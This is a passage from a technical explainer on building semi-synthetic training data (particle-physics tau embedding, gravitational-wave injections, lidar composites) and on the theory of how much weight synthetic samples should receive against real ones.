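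The collaboration selected more than 65 million events, about 97% of them from Z bosons decaying into muons. Analysts often require a muon to be isolated, with little other activity nearby, to reject false candidates. The collaboration avoided this requirement as far as it could, because it would have favoured collisions with little activity around the muons. The embedded taus would then have looked more isolated than real ones, and no simple correction factor could have fixed that.

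To remove a muon, the software deletes the hits along its track. In the calorimeters, the layers that measure energy, it also subtracts the typical energy of a passing muon from each cluster the muon crossed. If the remaining energy falls below the noise threshold, the software deletes the whole cluster.

The taus have to move as the muons did, with an adjustment for their larger mass. In the frame where the pair as a whole is at rest, each tau gets

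E = m/2 and p = √(E² − m_τ²),

where m is the mass of the recorded muon pair and m_τ is the mass of a tau. For a typical Z boson, m is about 91 GeV, so E is 45.5 GeV. A tau has a mass of 1.78 GeV, which gives a momentum of 45.47 GeV, compared with 45.50 for a muon. The change is so small that the new pair still balances the rest of the collision.

Neutrinos from the tau decays carry away some of the energy, so many simulated decays leave too little visible energy for later analyses. The software therefore simulates each decay 1,000 times and keeps the last attempt with enough visible energy. It weights the event by the fraction of attempts that had enough, multiplied by how often taus naturally decay in that way. If 300 attempts had enough, for example, the weight is 0.3 times that natural frequency. Since the software can turn every muon pair into whichever kind of tau decay the physicists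 need, the resulting samples are 5 to 60 times as large as the real ones.

The tau decay is simulated in an otherwise empty detector. Ideally the software would then merge the raw hits from the real and simulated events, but the simulated detector's geometry differs slightly from the real one, so it merges finished tracks and energy clusters instead. This makes the tau's tracks easier to reconstruct than they would be among the other particles of a real collision. As a result, the highest bin of the score that identifies taus decaying into hadrons (particles made of quarks) differed by 20% from a full simulation. The collaboration found that the overall effect on identification was small and corrected for it.

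#### Checking the join

The collaboration checked the procedure with closure tests, in which it applied the whole method to simulated muon collisions and compared the results with an ordinary simulation of the events it wanted to produce. The number of tau events agreed within 1%.

The most revealing version put simulated muons back into the same events, so any difference had to come from removing, re-simulating and reconstructing the muons. It exposed leftover energy from the original muons in the hadron calorimeter. The excess around a muon totaled less than 200 MeV, against tens of GeV for the muon itself, but was still visible in the muon's isolation score. It did not appear around embedded electrons, possibly because the reconstruction software counted the leftover energy as part of the electron.

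Closure tests cannot reveal an error in the simulated tau decay, because both sides of the comparison contain it. The collaboration therefore also compared the hybrid events with real tau-pair data from 2017, and the hybrid events matched the data better than fully simulated events did. A fit to the data found 1.00 ± 0.05 times the predicted number of tau events. The four types of decay gave values from 0.87 to 1.10, with larger uncertainties.

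The method has its own uncertainties, including 4% on the total number of events (2% for each muon) and 1.2% on the energy of taus that decay into hadrons. But analysts no longer need separate uncertainties for the rate at which Z bosons form or the energy of the surrounding jets, because both come from the recorded data.

The paper uses the hybrid events to estimate a background and does not report training a classifier on them. Training would probably require stricter checks. An extra 200 MeV hardly affects the result of a fixed cut on muon isolation, but a neural network that reads the energy deposits around a muon could learn to recognise the excess.

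### Adding computed waves to recorded noise

When two black holes merge, they send out gravitational waves, which detectors such as LIGO measure as tiny changes in the length of their arms. General relativity predicts the shape of the waves very accurately, but nobody can predict the detectors' noise. It drifts over time and contains glitches, short bursts that sometimes resemble a merger and often have no known cause. The detectors had found only 90 events by the end of their third observing run, far too few to train a neural network.

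Researchers therefore add computed waves to recorded noise:

d(t) = n(t) + h(t),

where n is the noise, h is the wave as that detector would measure it, and d is the training sample. The noise does not react to such a faint wave, so simple addition is enough. Nothing has to come out of the recordings either, as long as the builder avoids stretches that contain known events.

The wave has to reach the two detectors with the right delay and relative strength. The builder also has to control how well it stands out, which depends on the recording. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio ρ, with

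ρ² = 4 ∫ |h(f)|² / S(f) df,

where h(f) is the strength of the wave at frequency f and S(f) is the power of the noise there. If the noise power quadruples at every frequency, ρ halves, so the same wave can be an easy example in one hour's recording and a hopeless one in another's.

A real gravitational wave crosses both detectors within about 10 milliseconds, so pairing Hanford noise with Livingston noise from a different time gives a new noise example with no shared signal. In *Identifying and Mitigating Machine Learning Biases for the Gravitational Wave Detection Problem*, Nagarajan and Messenger (2025) had about 160 days of noise, or 1.15 million separate 12-second windows per detector, which makes about 1.3 trillion possible pairs. But the same glitches recur across these pairs, so the benefit of adding more levels off.

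If every inserted wave has its merger at the same point in the window, a network may also learn to check only that point. To prevent this, Mobilia, Dal Canton and Guidi (2026), in *Deep learning search for gravitational waves from compact binary coalescence*, shifted their four-second windows at random by up to 0.2 seconds. They tested their search only in simulated noise, so its performance on real recordings is unknown.

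#### The 2022 challenge

*MLGWSC-1* (Schäfer, Zelenka and colleagues, 2022) compared six search programs on the same hidden test data, with a month of data at each of four difficulty levels. Four of the programs were neural networks. The main program they were compared against was PyCBC, a standard search program that matches the data against a large bank of computed waveforms and checks each match for signs of a glitch.

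The score was the sensitive distance, the radius of a sphere with the same volume as the region of space a search effectively covers. It depends on how many false alarms one accepts. The table shows each network's distance as a percentage of PyCBC's at one false alarm per month. The last two columns use the same kinds of signal, so only the noise differs.

| Network | Simplest simulated noise | Varying simulated noise | Real noise |
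|---|---|---|---|
| TPI FSU Jena | 95% | 94% | 0% |
| Virgo-AUTh | 85% | 79% | 71% |
| CNN-Coinc | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| MFCNN | 31% | 23% | 42% |

The best result was 95% in simulated noise and about 70% in real noise, from two different networks. The Jena network, which did best in simulated noise, found nothing in real noise even at ten false alarms a month. The shortfall is larger in volume than in distance because volume grows with the cube of distance. A search that reaches 70% of the distance covers only about a third of the volume.

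All four teams trained on computed signals in real noise, so good composites did not guarantee success on real recordings. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the Jena network's fairly simple design may have limited its ability to learn what glitches look like. Recorded noise still seems to have been better for training than simulated noise. The Virgo-AUTh team found that a network trained in real noise did well in both kinds, while one trained in simulated noise did well in other simulated noise but less well in real noise.

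#### What Sage changed

Nagarajan and Messenger argue that the way researchers build and use these composites makes networks learn some signals much better than others. They list 11 such biases and built a search program called Sage to counter them.

Several of the biases come from the signals. Lighter black holes take longer to merge, so their signals last longer, up to about 12.7 seconds in the challenge. AresGW, a later search from the Virgo-AUTh team, was trained on one-second windows, which cut off most of a signal that long. Sage uses 12-second windows and samples the slow early part less often to keep the input small. Some earlier training sets also, in effect, mislabelled waves by marking them as signals when they were too faint to tell from noise. Sage sets a minimum signal-to-noise ratio of 5 and makes most signals fairly faint, so that the network trains on hard but detectable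 cases.

Other changes add variety. AresGW used 38,000 computed waves, each inserted into 19 stretches of noise. Sage computes a new wave for every signal it trains on, about 40 million in all. It also recolours some of the noise by flattening a recording's spectrum and imposing one measured at another time. Its network has features suited to long signals and is also trained to estimate each signal's mass and merger time.

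They object to the challenge's score as well. Sensitive distance weights each detected signal by

(M / M_max)^(5/2),

where M is the chirp mass, a combination of the two black holes' masses that largely determines how the signal evolves. A detection with a chirp mass of 40 suns counts 32 times as much as one with a chirp mass of 10. The weighting corrects for the fact that the organisers placed lighter mergers closer, but it lets a network that misses many light mergers achieve a good score. For example, AresGW had a slightly greater distance than PyCBC in real noise at one false alarm a month, 1,574 megaparsecs against 1,539, although it found a quarter fewer signals.

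The table below therefore counts the signals found in the challenge's month of real noise.

| Search | Ten false alarms a month | One false alarm a month |
|---|---|---|
| PyCBC | 4,364 | 3,857 |
| AresGW | 3,878 | 2,893 |
| Sage, noise recoloured with spectra from the training months | 4,731 | 3,306 |
| Sage, noise recoloured with spectra from the test month | 4,760 | 4,290 |

Sage's reported gain of 11.2% over PyCBC comes from the last row. The team trained that version using noise spectra from the test month, though not the recordings themselves. They also saved several versions of the network during training and used the test data to pick the best. With spectra from the training months only, Sage found 14% fewer signals than PyCBC at one false alarm a month, but 8% more at ten a month.

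Nagarajan and Messenger attribute the improvement to the wider variety of spectra rather than the overlap with the test month. They show that the version with the test month's spectra also recognised a signal more confidently in noise from the training months. This is reasonable evidence, but they checked only one signal at a fixed loudness. Recolouring with spectra from a third period would have been a cleaner test. The results in the strictest column are also fragile, because in one month of noise the threshold depends on only the one or two most signal-like noise events.

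Sage did not remove every bias. The best version drew both masses evenly, which leaves only 4.6% of signals longer than four seconds. A version that shifted towards longer signals halfway through training found only 3,341 signals at one false alarm a month, even with the test month's spectra. Nagarajan and Messenger think this version's weakness was rejecting noise. PyCBC might do better if its developers tuned it to the masses used in the test.

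### Placing vehicles in scanned streets

A lidar scanner fires laser beams in many directions and records how far each travels before hitting something, which produces a cloud of points. The street background that a self-driving car scans takes a lot of work to model by hand, but cars have well-known shapes. *Augmented LiDAR Simulator for Autonomous Driving* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) therefore combines scans of real streets with simulated traffic.

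The team drove a survey-grade scanner along each street several times, until the scanned points lay about a centimetre apart. A neural network then marked vehicles and other movable objects, and people corrected its mistakes. The team removed these objects and filled the holes with surrounding points. Only buildings, road and trees remain, so this also avoids having recorded traffic that fails to react to the simulated objects added later.

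Placement mattered a great deal. The team mapped where each type of object appears in labelled real traffic and which direction it faces, then drew new positions from that map. The simulator traced each beam to the first surface it met, whether scanned or simulated, so a car hid whatever stood behind it. It also estimated the strength of each returning pulse and dropped the weak ones. In this model, air weakens a pulse by a factor of exp(−0.004 · D) over a distance of D metres, which leaves about 67% at 100 metres. The team also measured the beam angles of real scanners, which differed from the ideal angles by one to three degrees.

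They tested the results on KITTI, a public collection of real driving scans. The scores below are average precision for object detection, out of 100. A detection counts as correct if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 50% or 70%, where overlap is the volume the boxes share divided by the volume they cover together.

| Training data | 50% overlap | 70% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fully simulated scans from CARLA | 45.2 | 15.3 |
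| Simulated objects in scanned streets | 66.1 | 30.0 |
| Real scans | 83.5 | 64.8 |
| CARLA, then fine-tuning on real data | 84.8 | 65.9 |
| Scanned streets, then fine-tuning on real data | 85.4 | 71.5 |

The composites were much better than CARLA's scans, and after fine-tuning they added nearly seven points at the stricter threshold. Some of the advantage may come from the placement and beam model, since the simulators differed in more than the background. The composites did not match real scans here. According to the abstract, detectors trained only on simulated scans came within two percentage points of those trained on real data, but on KITTI the gap was 17 points at the looser threshold and 35 at the stricter one.

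#### The 2026 UrbanTwin challenge

The UrbanTwin challenge asked for detectors that work on real scans from a fixed roadside lidar after training only on synthetic ones. *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (Kumar and Soni, 2026) describes an entry that finished joint first. It represents the background with a statistical model of many recordings. For each small range of beam directions, Kumar and Soni measured how far the beam usually travels, how much that distance varies, and how often nothing comes back.

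This scanner's data store missing returns as points at the origin. They make up about 31% of the points in the scoring area, so a simulator that left them out would produce scans visibly different from real ones. The pair then placed 14 to 35 simulated vehicles and pedestrians on the modelled ground and deleted the background points hidden behind them.

Even so, the simulated trucks were the wrong size. They were about 8.5 metres long and 3.6 metres high, while the vehicles labelled as trucks in the real data, which include vans, were typically about 6 metres long. A detector learns the size of an object along with its appearance, and the challenge required a 50% overlap between the predicted and labelled boxes. Suppose a real van is 6 metres long and 2.5 metres high, and the detector predicts a truck of the simulated size in the right place with the right width. The overlap is (6 × 2.5)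 / (8.5 × 3.6), or 49%, so the detection fails. Kumar and Soni added 3,000 scenes with trucks between 4.6 and 6.8 metres long, but they report that validation still failed to predict the test result, particularly for trucks.

The real scanner also leans by about 6.5 degrees, which tilts the whole scene, while the ground in the synthetic scans is level. At 40 metres, that tilt shifts heights by about 4.6 metres. Rotating each real scan to level its ground more than doubled the average precision on real scans.

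The challenge also scored realism by pooling the points from 50 synthetic scans and comparing a sample of 10,000 of them with real points. Kumar and Soni adjusted the share of missing returns and the distribution of distances to match the real data. This kind of score can reveal an incorrect number of missing returns, but it is a poor check on trucks because an overlong truck changes very few of the pooled points.

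### Pasted objects and visible edges

The simplest composite is an object cut out of one photograph and pasted into another. Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert found in *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) that a detector trained on such pictures can learn to look for the pasted edge instead of the object. Smoother blending helps only partly, because every blending method leaves its own pattern. The researchers therefore made several copies of each scene that differed only in blending, including one with none. Because the edges varied while the correct answer stayed the same, they were a less useful cue for the detector.

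Builders can apply the same idea to other composites when they cannot remove the trace completely. They can also put the same kind of trace in the samples without the object. For example, a builder who filters or rescales the noise before adding a gravitational wave should do the same to the noise-only samples.

### Reactions that nobody recorded

A composite sample can include the inserted part's effect on the rest of the sample only if the builder computes it. Geometry or addition is enough to compute shadows, hidden points and overlapping waves, but not how people would react to the inserted part.

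Suppose an engineer adds a simulated jaywalker to a recording of a real drive. If the image is realistic, a detector can learn from it to recognize the pedestrian. But the real driver saw an empty road and kept going at 50 km/h, so a planner that learns to imitate the driver would learn to drive into pedestrians. The engineer could replace the driver's action with braking, but then the recorded car behind would also have to brake, and the cameras would have to show the street from positions where the real car wasn't at those moments.

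Software can re-render the street from a new path, as in AutoScale's synthetic driving scenes. But if the other road users replay their recorded movements, a pedestrian who waited at the kerb for the real car will still wait after the simulated one has stopped to let her cross. Simulating her response would fix this, but it requires a model of human behaviour, which is much less certain than a model of a car's shape. The same problem arises when a robot touches an object, since a simulated gripper cannot push a cup in a recorded video.

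The surroundings also have to come from real recordings. CMS can embed taus only where its detector could have picked up the original muons, and scans of a street made only on dry days contain no wet roads. Inserting more vehicles into those scans varies the traffic but not the weather.

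## Working out how much a synthetic sample is worth

An engineer has to decide how much the synthetic samples should count in training. For the lamp switch, the average of four real presses had an expected squared error of 0.0625, and the average of ten thousand simulated presses had an expected squared error of 0.16. A blend of 72% of the real average and 28% of the simulated one has an expected squared error of about 0.045, which is lower than that of either average alone.

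### The best blend of two averages

Suppose there are n real samples with variance s², and m synthetic samples with the same variance but an average that is off by b. The engineer estimates the true average as

(1 − w) · (real average) + w · (synthetic average),

where w is the synthetic weight. Only the synthetic part is biased, so the bias of the blend is w · b. If the samples are independent, the variance of the blend is (1 − w)² · s²/n + w² · s²/m. Adding the squared bias to the variance gives

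error = (1 − w)² · A + w² · B, with A = s²/n and B = s²/m + b².

A is the error of the real average alone and B is the error of the synthetic average alone. The blend is best where the derivative, −2(1 − w)A + 2wB, equals zero, which gives

w = A / (A + B) and error = AB / (A + B).

The second formula is easier to interpret as 1/error = 1/A + 1/B. Multiplying both sides by s² turns each term into a number of real samples. The blend is as accurate as n + s²/B real samples, so the synthetic samples are worth

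s²/B = 1 / (1/m + b²/s²)

real ones. However large m becomes, this number stays below s²/b². For the lamp switch the limit is 0.25/0.16, so even a million simulated presses are worth fewer than 1.6 real ones. If the simulated average were off by only 0.1 newtons, the limit would be 25. The first s²/b² synthetic samples already provide half of the maximum value, and ten times as many provide about 91%, so there is little point in running the simulator much longer than that.

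### Two regions with different gaps

As an invented example, suppose one simulator covers two regions, each with 100 real samples, 10,000 synthetic samples and s² = 1. The bias is 0.05 in the first region and 0.5 in the second.

| | Well simulated (b = 0.05) | Badly simulated (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Error with real samples only | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Error after pooling all samples equally | 0.0025 | 0.245 |
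| Best synthetic weight | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Error at the best weight | 0.0021 | 0.0096 |
| Worth of the 10,000 synthetic samples | 385 real samples | 4 real samples |
| Error at the best weight after adding 100 real samples | 0.0017 | 0.0049 |

In the first region, the synthetic data reduce the error by almost 80%, and even pooling works well. In the second region, the synthetic data hardly help even at the best weight, and pooling makes the error about 25 times as large as with real data alone. Pooling weights every sample equally, so the synthetic samples get 99% of the weight.

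The last row shows that another 100 real samples lower the error by 0.00035 in the first region and by 0.0047 in the second, about 13 times as much. If both regions matter equally and the engineer can afford 200 real samples, all 200 should go to the badly simulated region. The average error over the two regions is then 0.0038, compared with 0.0058 for an even split.

With 100 real samples in each region, the best single weight for both regions is 0.07. It gives an average error of 0.0093 and achieves less than a fifth of the improvement that separate weights provide. If an engineer tuned the weight in the well-simulated region and then used it everywhere, the error in the other region would be 0.158, about 16 times the error from real samples alone.

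The formula requires b, which nobody knows in advance. The difference between the real and synthetic averages estimates b, but with 100 real samples that estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, which is small enough to reveal a bias of 0.5 but not one of 0.05. Biases too small to detect do less damage. If b is smaller than the standard error of the real average, then b² is smaller than A, and relying entirely on a huge synthetic sample would be no worse than relying on the real one. Slightly larger biases are more of a problem, because a bias of 0.2 would go undetected about half the time, yet relying on the synthetic data alone would then quadruple the error.

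### A threshold from 2010

Researchers who study domain adaptation, which means training on data from one source for use on another, worked on this tradeoff before synthetic data became common. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered cases such as a spam filter trained on many people's email and then adapted to a new user who has marked only a few messages. They proved an upper limit on the error of a classifier that minimises a weighted sum of its errors on the two sources. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and writing n for the scarce samples and m for the plentiful ones, the part that depends on the weight is

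√( d · [ (1 − w)²/n + w²/m ] ) + w · G,

where d measures how flexible the classifier is and G measures the mismatch between the sources.

The first term is the random error and the second is the bias, as in the blend, but here they are added without being squared. Raising w slightly from zero lowers the first term by about w · √(d/n) and raises the second by w · G. If n is larger than d/G², any use of the second source makes the limit worse, even if that source supplies unlimited data. With d = 1,601 and G = 0.715, which roughly match the paper's experiments, the threshold is about 3,130 real samples.

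The threshold d/G² has the same form as s²/b². The average has no sharp cut-off, because putting a small weight w on the synthetic data adds only w²b² to its squared error. The cut-off therefore comes from the way the limit adds up errors, and better training might still gain a little from synthetic data beyond it. The practical conclusion is similar, because once there are s²/b² real samples, synthetic data can at most halve the squared error of an average.

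Ben-David and colleagues tested the idea on Amazon reviews, using reviews of other products to help classify clothing reviews as positive or negative. The measured error was usually lowest at an intermediate weight, and the weight that minimised their formula gave low measured error. The formula was far too loose to predict the error itself.

To estimate the mismatch, they trained a classifier to tell the two sources apart, much like the real-or-synthetic check described earlier. G also includes the best single classifier's combined error on both sources. They ignored this error because words of praise mean much the same in reviews of any product. For a simulator that produces wrong answers, this error could be the largest part of G, and a check without labels would miss it.

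### A scaling law for trained models

*Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) extended the blend to trained models. "Surrogate" data can be any cheaper substitute for the real data. Training minimises the weighted loss introduced earlier, (1 − w) · L_real + w · L_syn, so the total weight on each dataset no longer depends on its number of samples. With 100 real and 10,000 synthetic images, for example, w = 0.3 makes each real image count about 233 times as much as a synthetic one.

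They propose that the excess error, which is the error above the best achievable, approximately follows

w² · F + [ w² · (S − F)^(1/β) + (1 − w)² · R^(1/β) ]^β.

R is the excess error of a model trained only on real data, and S is the excess error of a model trained only on surrogate data. Both models are tested on real data. F is the value that S would approach with unlimited surrogate data. The exponent β sets how fast the error shrinks, roughly as 1/n^β for n samples. When β = 1, F cancels and the formula becomes (1 − w)²R + w²S, the same as the formula for the average.

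Surrogate data helps less when β is smaller. For example, when R = 0.10, S = 0.20 and F = 0.18, a β of 1 gives a best weight of 1/3, and the excess error falls from 0.10 to 0.067. A β of 0.5 gives a best weight of about 0.28, and the excess error falls only to 0.086. An engineer therefore needs learning curves as well as two single scores. Jain and colleagues suggest estimating β and the best achievable error by training on real datasets of several sizes, estimating S and F by training on surrogate data alone, and then choosing the w that minimises the formula.

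They tested this on several kinds of data, averaging ten runs for each combination of sizes and weight. One test used IMDB film reviews as the real data and Rotten Tomatoes or Goodreads reviews as surrogates. Another used photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class collection, and added CIFAR-100, which has different pictures and classes. A third used women with cancer as the target population and men's records as the surrogate. The formula followed the measured error fairly closely in most cases. On the film reviews, results with equal weighting sometimes got worse as surrogate data were added, while results with the best weighting kept improving.

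In these tests, Jain and colleagues took R and S from the test set, so the curve was bound to be correct at w = 0 and w = 1, and the experiments checked only its shape in between. The surrogate data in all three tests were real data from other sources, so the tests do not show how well the law works for simulated data.

Another practical difficulty is choosing the weight without using too much real data. They recommend trying a range of weights and scoring each on held-out real samples. They prove that this gets close to the best possible weight in one of their settings, linear regression with about as many coefficients as samples. The film-review test used 10,000 held-out real reviews for this. The fruit detector described earlier had only 50 real photographs for training, and a project of that size could only distinguish between very different weights.

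### Why unrelated data can help

In the averaging formula, AB/(A + B) is smaller than A for any value of B, so even synthetic data with a huge bias should improve the estimate a little. This is because giving the synthetic data a small weight w removes about 2wA from the error and adds only w²(A + B).

Jain and colleagues connect this to Stein's paradox, a result in statistics. When someone estimates three or more averages at once, pulling them all towards any fixed point by a carefully chosen amount lowers the total expected error. Choosing the right amount requires knowing the bias when there are only one or two averages, but with three or more, the real samples provide enough information to choose it.

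The gain can come from regularisation alone, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting the noise in a small dataset. In one of their simulated experiments, they fitted a linear rule with 500 coefficients to 1,000 real samples and added surrogate data from an unrelated rule, at right angles to the true one. The mixture still had a lower error than the real data alone. In this setting, a very large surrogate dataset acts as a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards the surrogate rule. An ordinary penalty pulls them towards zero, which was a better target because it was closer to the true rule. Both rules had length 1, so the true rule was at a squared distance of 1 from zero and 2 from the surrogate rule.

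The experiment set the ordinary regularisation penalty close to zero. A well-tuned penalty would probably have helped at least as much as the unrelated data. An engineer should therefore tune the regularisation of the real-only baseline before attributing an improvement to the content of the synthetic samples.

### The U-shaped error curve

If the real dataset stays the same size and synthetic samples count as much as real ones, adding more of them often helps at first and then hurts. Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, analysed this U-shaped curve and the ratio at its lowest point. They treat the synthetic data as unlimited, so it has bias but no random error. For kernel regression, which predicts from the most similar training examples, they prove that the test error is at most a constant times

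(G + σ²) / (N · λ²) + λ^(2 − 1/(4r)) · G.

Here N is the number of real samples, σ² is the noise in their answers, G is the gap between the true function and the one behind the synthetic data, and r describes how smooth the functions are. λ equals w/(1 − w), which is roughly the number of synthetic samples per real one. The first term shrinks as λ grows and the second increases, so the sum has a minimum. Ignoring constants, it lies at

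λ* = [ (G + σ²) / (N · G) ]^(4r/(16r + 1)).

With r = 2, the value in their illustration, the exponent is about 0.24, so using sixteen times as much real data halves the best ratio. If the noise is much larger than the gap, cutting the generator's gap to a tenth of its size raises the best ratio by only about 75%.

The formula describes the shape of the error curve better than its height. Its first term grows without limit as λ approaches zero, but real-only training has a finite error, so the formula can't show whether the best mixture beats the real-only baseline.

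A more general theorem in the same paper covers other models, provided that their outputs cannot change too abruptly and that the loss is smooth and strongly convex. It also requires enough real data, a low best achievable error and a small gap between the synthetic and real distributions. The gap is a single Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the synthetic samples to turn their distribution into the real one.

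Shidani and colleagues report that error follows a U-shaped curve as synthetic data is added, both on CIFAR-10 and on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. In the scan experiment, they trained a network on 100 real scans (about 4,500 slices) to outline lesions, and tested it on another 20. For each real sample, they added between 0.25 and 8 synthetic ones from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Moderate amounts lowered the error and large amounts raised it, while adding real scans kept helping. The U became sharper when they made the synthetic scans worse by stopping the denoising early.

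The diffusion model had trained on the remaining scans from the same source, part of a collection of over 200,000, so some of the benefit probably came from real scans that the lesion network was never trained on directly. A hospital with only 100 scans would have a much weaker generator, and its best ratio would probably be lower.

The predicted optimum also depends on how the images are scaled, which should not matter. With the original pixel values, the formula gave a ratio of 1.96, close to the observed best of about 2. After the images were rescaled to unit variance, it gave 0.12. Shidani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their rule of thumb of one or two synthetic samples per real one rests more on the experiments than on the theorem, and it does not hold everywhere. For example, *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) compared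 30 ratios and found that seven to one was best.

### The error floor

The U-shaped curve appears when the real dataset stays fixed. If the real and synthetic datasets grow together, with the synthetic share fixed at p, pooling gives the average an error of

p² · b² + s²/(n + m).

The second term disappears as the dataset grows, but the first does not. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for linear regression, where the error that remains is p² times the average squared difference between the real and synthetic answers. They emphasise that a synthetic share as small as 1% can stop larger datasets from improving the model.

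The floor matters less when the synthetic share is small. With s² = 1 and b = 0.5, a 10% share leaves a floor of 0.0025, which is the error of 400 real samples. A 1% share leaves a floor of 0.000025, the error of 40,000 real samples, so it would hardly affect a project with a few thousand samples. In language-model training, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on rephrased text mixed with natural text did not necessarily make performance worse at the scales tested.

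Dohmatob and colleagues also argue that the weighting of Jain and colleagues cannot remove the floor, because any fixed weight on the synthetic data leaves one. This is compatible with the scaling law. As n grows, A shrinks, so the best weight A/(A + B) shrinks towards zero. Retuning the weight as n grows avoids the floor, but with enough real data the synthetic samples contribute almost nothing.

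Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, showed that the same floor appears with a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on a few samples at a time. They also showed that training on the synthetic data first and the real data afterwards removes the floor without changing the synthetic share. In simulations with 5,000 features and up to 50,000 samples, the error of mixed training levelled off at a value roughly proportional to p², while the error of two-stage training kept falling. They saw the same pattern with a small image network on CIFAR-10 and with language models trained on Wikipedia text.

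A model with one coefficient shows why the order matters. Let δ be the bias of the synthetic rule, σ² the noise in the M synthetic answers, and e₀ the model's error before any training. Li and Zou prove that the two-stage model's error minus that of a model trained only on real data is

½ · [ (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂) … (1 − γ_N) ]² · (δ² + σ²/M − e₀²),

where γ₁ to γ_N are the step sizes of the N updates on real data. Synthetic pretraining helps exactly when δ² + σ²/M is less than e₀², that is, when it leaves the model closer to the truth than it was at the start. A randomly initialised model may benefit from a fairly poor simulator, while the same simulator could harm a model that is already good.

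Each real update shrinks the difference, whether it is a benefit or a harm. After 50 updates with a step size of 0.05, the squared product is about 0.006, so almost none of the synthetic stage's effect remains. This removes the floor, but it also removes the benefit of useful synthetic data. In the two-region example, running real-data training to completion would return the real average, with an error of 0.0100 in both regions, and lose the benefit of synthetic data worth 385 real samples in the first region. Stopping early would keep some of that benefit and some of the bias. Neural networks have many possible solutions, so the synthetic stage may have a more lasting effect on them than on this simple model.

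### When the gap varies by region

Each theorem holds under its own assumptions about how real and synthetic data may differ.

| Source | Setting | Allowed difference | Can the gap vary by region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues | Two-class classifiers of limited flexibility | Inputs and answers, but useful only if one classifier does well on both | No, but each of several sources can have its own gap |
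| Jain and colleagues | Averages, smooth functions and regression, with synthetic samples independent of the real ones | The quantity or rule behind the data, and its noise | No, one weight and one limiting error |
| Shidani and colleagues | Kernel regression and other smooth models, with unlimited synthetic data | One overall distance | No |
| Dohmatob and colleagues, Li and Zou | Mainly linear regression | Answers, with the same distribution of inputs | No, one synthetic share |
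| *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* | Two-class classifiers trained only on synthetic data | Inputs, with the same correct answers | Partly, as covered and missed inputs |
| Qi and colleagues | Classification of curves | Shape of the curves within each class | By class |

The last two come closest to what a semi-synthetic dataset needs. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* assumes that every synthetic label is correct and divides the real inputs into those the synthetic data cover and those they miss. The usual guarantees carry over to the covered inputs, as long as no kind of input is much rarer in the synthetic data than in reality. No amount of synthetic data gives a guarantee for the missed inputs. As an extreme example, the paper deliberately constructs an image classifier with an error of at most 0.5% on generated pictures but 99.25% on real ones.

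Ordinary training produced nothing like that. Among normally trained networks, those with lower error on synthetic images also tended to have lower error on real ones. The study also gives a guarantee for cases where neither the classifier nor the true answer can change abruptly between similar inputs, because a real sample near a synthetic one is then unlikely to be misclassified. Regions far from any synthetic sample still need real data.

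Qi, Dai and Zhu (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Functional Data*, allow the generator to be more accurate for some classes than for others. Their data are curves, such as a year of daily temperatures or the movement of a joint while someone walks. They prove a limit on the error of a classifier trained on real and synthetic curves together. The limit depends on the generation error in each class and on how the synthetic curves are divided among the classes. The proof allows the generator and the classifier to be trained on the same real curves, while the analysis by Jain and colleagues requires independent samples. In their experiments with unbalanced classes, the largest gain came from giving the synthetic curves to the smaller class.

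Qi and colleagues studied classes, which are answers for the model to predict. They did not study regions, which are sets of inputs such as "gripper touching the switch." They also note that nobody can compute the generation error in their theorems, so nobody can use the theorems directly to choose how many synthetic samples to use in each class.

The averaging formula extends to regions if the engineer treats each one as a separate problem. With a fixed synthetic share p everywhere, the floor is p² · Σ f_k · b_k², where f_k is the share of real-world inputs in region k and b_k is the bias there. If the two invented regions are equally common, about 99% of the floor comes from the badly simulated one, so removing the synthetic samples from that region alone would remove nearly all of the floor.

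For a trained model, the engineer can replace A in each region with the measured error of a model trained on real data, replace B with that of a model trained on synthetic data, and use the weight A/(A + B). This weight is only a starting point, because one network learns all the regions together and what it learns in one can affect another. For example, a formula that treats each region separately would not have predicted that the co-trained lamp robot would fail to reach three positions its simulated data covered.

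## Setting the mixture for robots, driving and images

The formula A/(A + B) gives only a starting weight, so engineers train the model on several mixtures and compare the results on real data. Before that, they have to decide how to combine the two sources.

### Pooling, weighting and fine-tuning

The simplest method is to pool the real and synthetic samples, which gives the synthetic data a weight equal to its share of the samples. With 50 real samples and 3,000 synthetic ones, that weight is 98.4%.

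Engineers can set the share of synthetic samples in each batch, the small group of samples that a model processes before each update, separately from their share of the dataset. To do this, they choose the probability w that any place in a batch goes to a synthetic sample. With n real and m synthetic samples, the probability of drawing a given synthetic sample is then w/m, and the probability of drawing a given real one is (1 − w)/n.

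In fine-tuning on real data, the model trains first on the synthetic samples and then on the real ones. The engineer chooses how long each stage lasts instead of setting a single weight for the mixture.

Trabucco, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trade-offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data*, trained object detectors on 32 to 512 real photographs and ten synthetic images per photograph. They made each batch half real and half synthetic, so the synthetic share was 91% but the synthetic weight was 50%. With 32 photographs, their 3,000 updates on batches of 16 used each photograph about 750 times and each synthetic image about 75 times. Pooling would have used every image about 136 times and given the synthetic images 91% of the loss. Readers can't tell from the ten-to-one ratio alone which method was used, so a paper should report both the synthetic share and the synthetic weight.

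If the weight on synthetic data stays fixed, adding synthetic images doesn't change the balance between real and synthetic data, but the model sees each synthetic image less often. Trabucco and colleagues found that performance kept improving as they added synthetic images this way.

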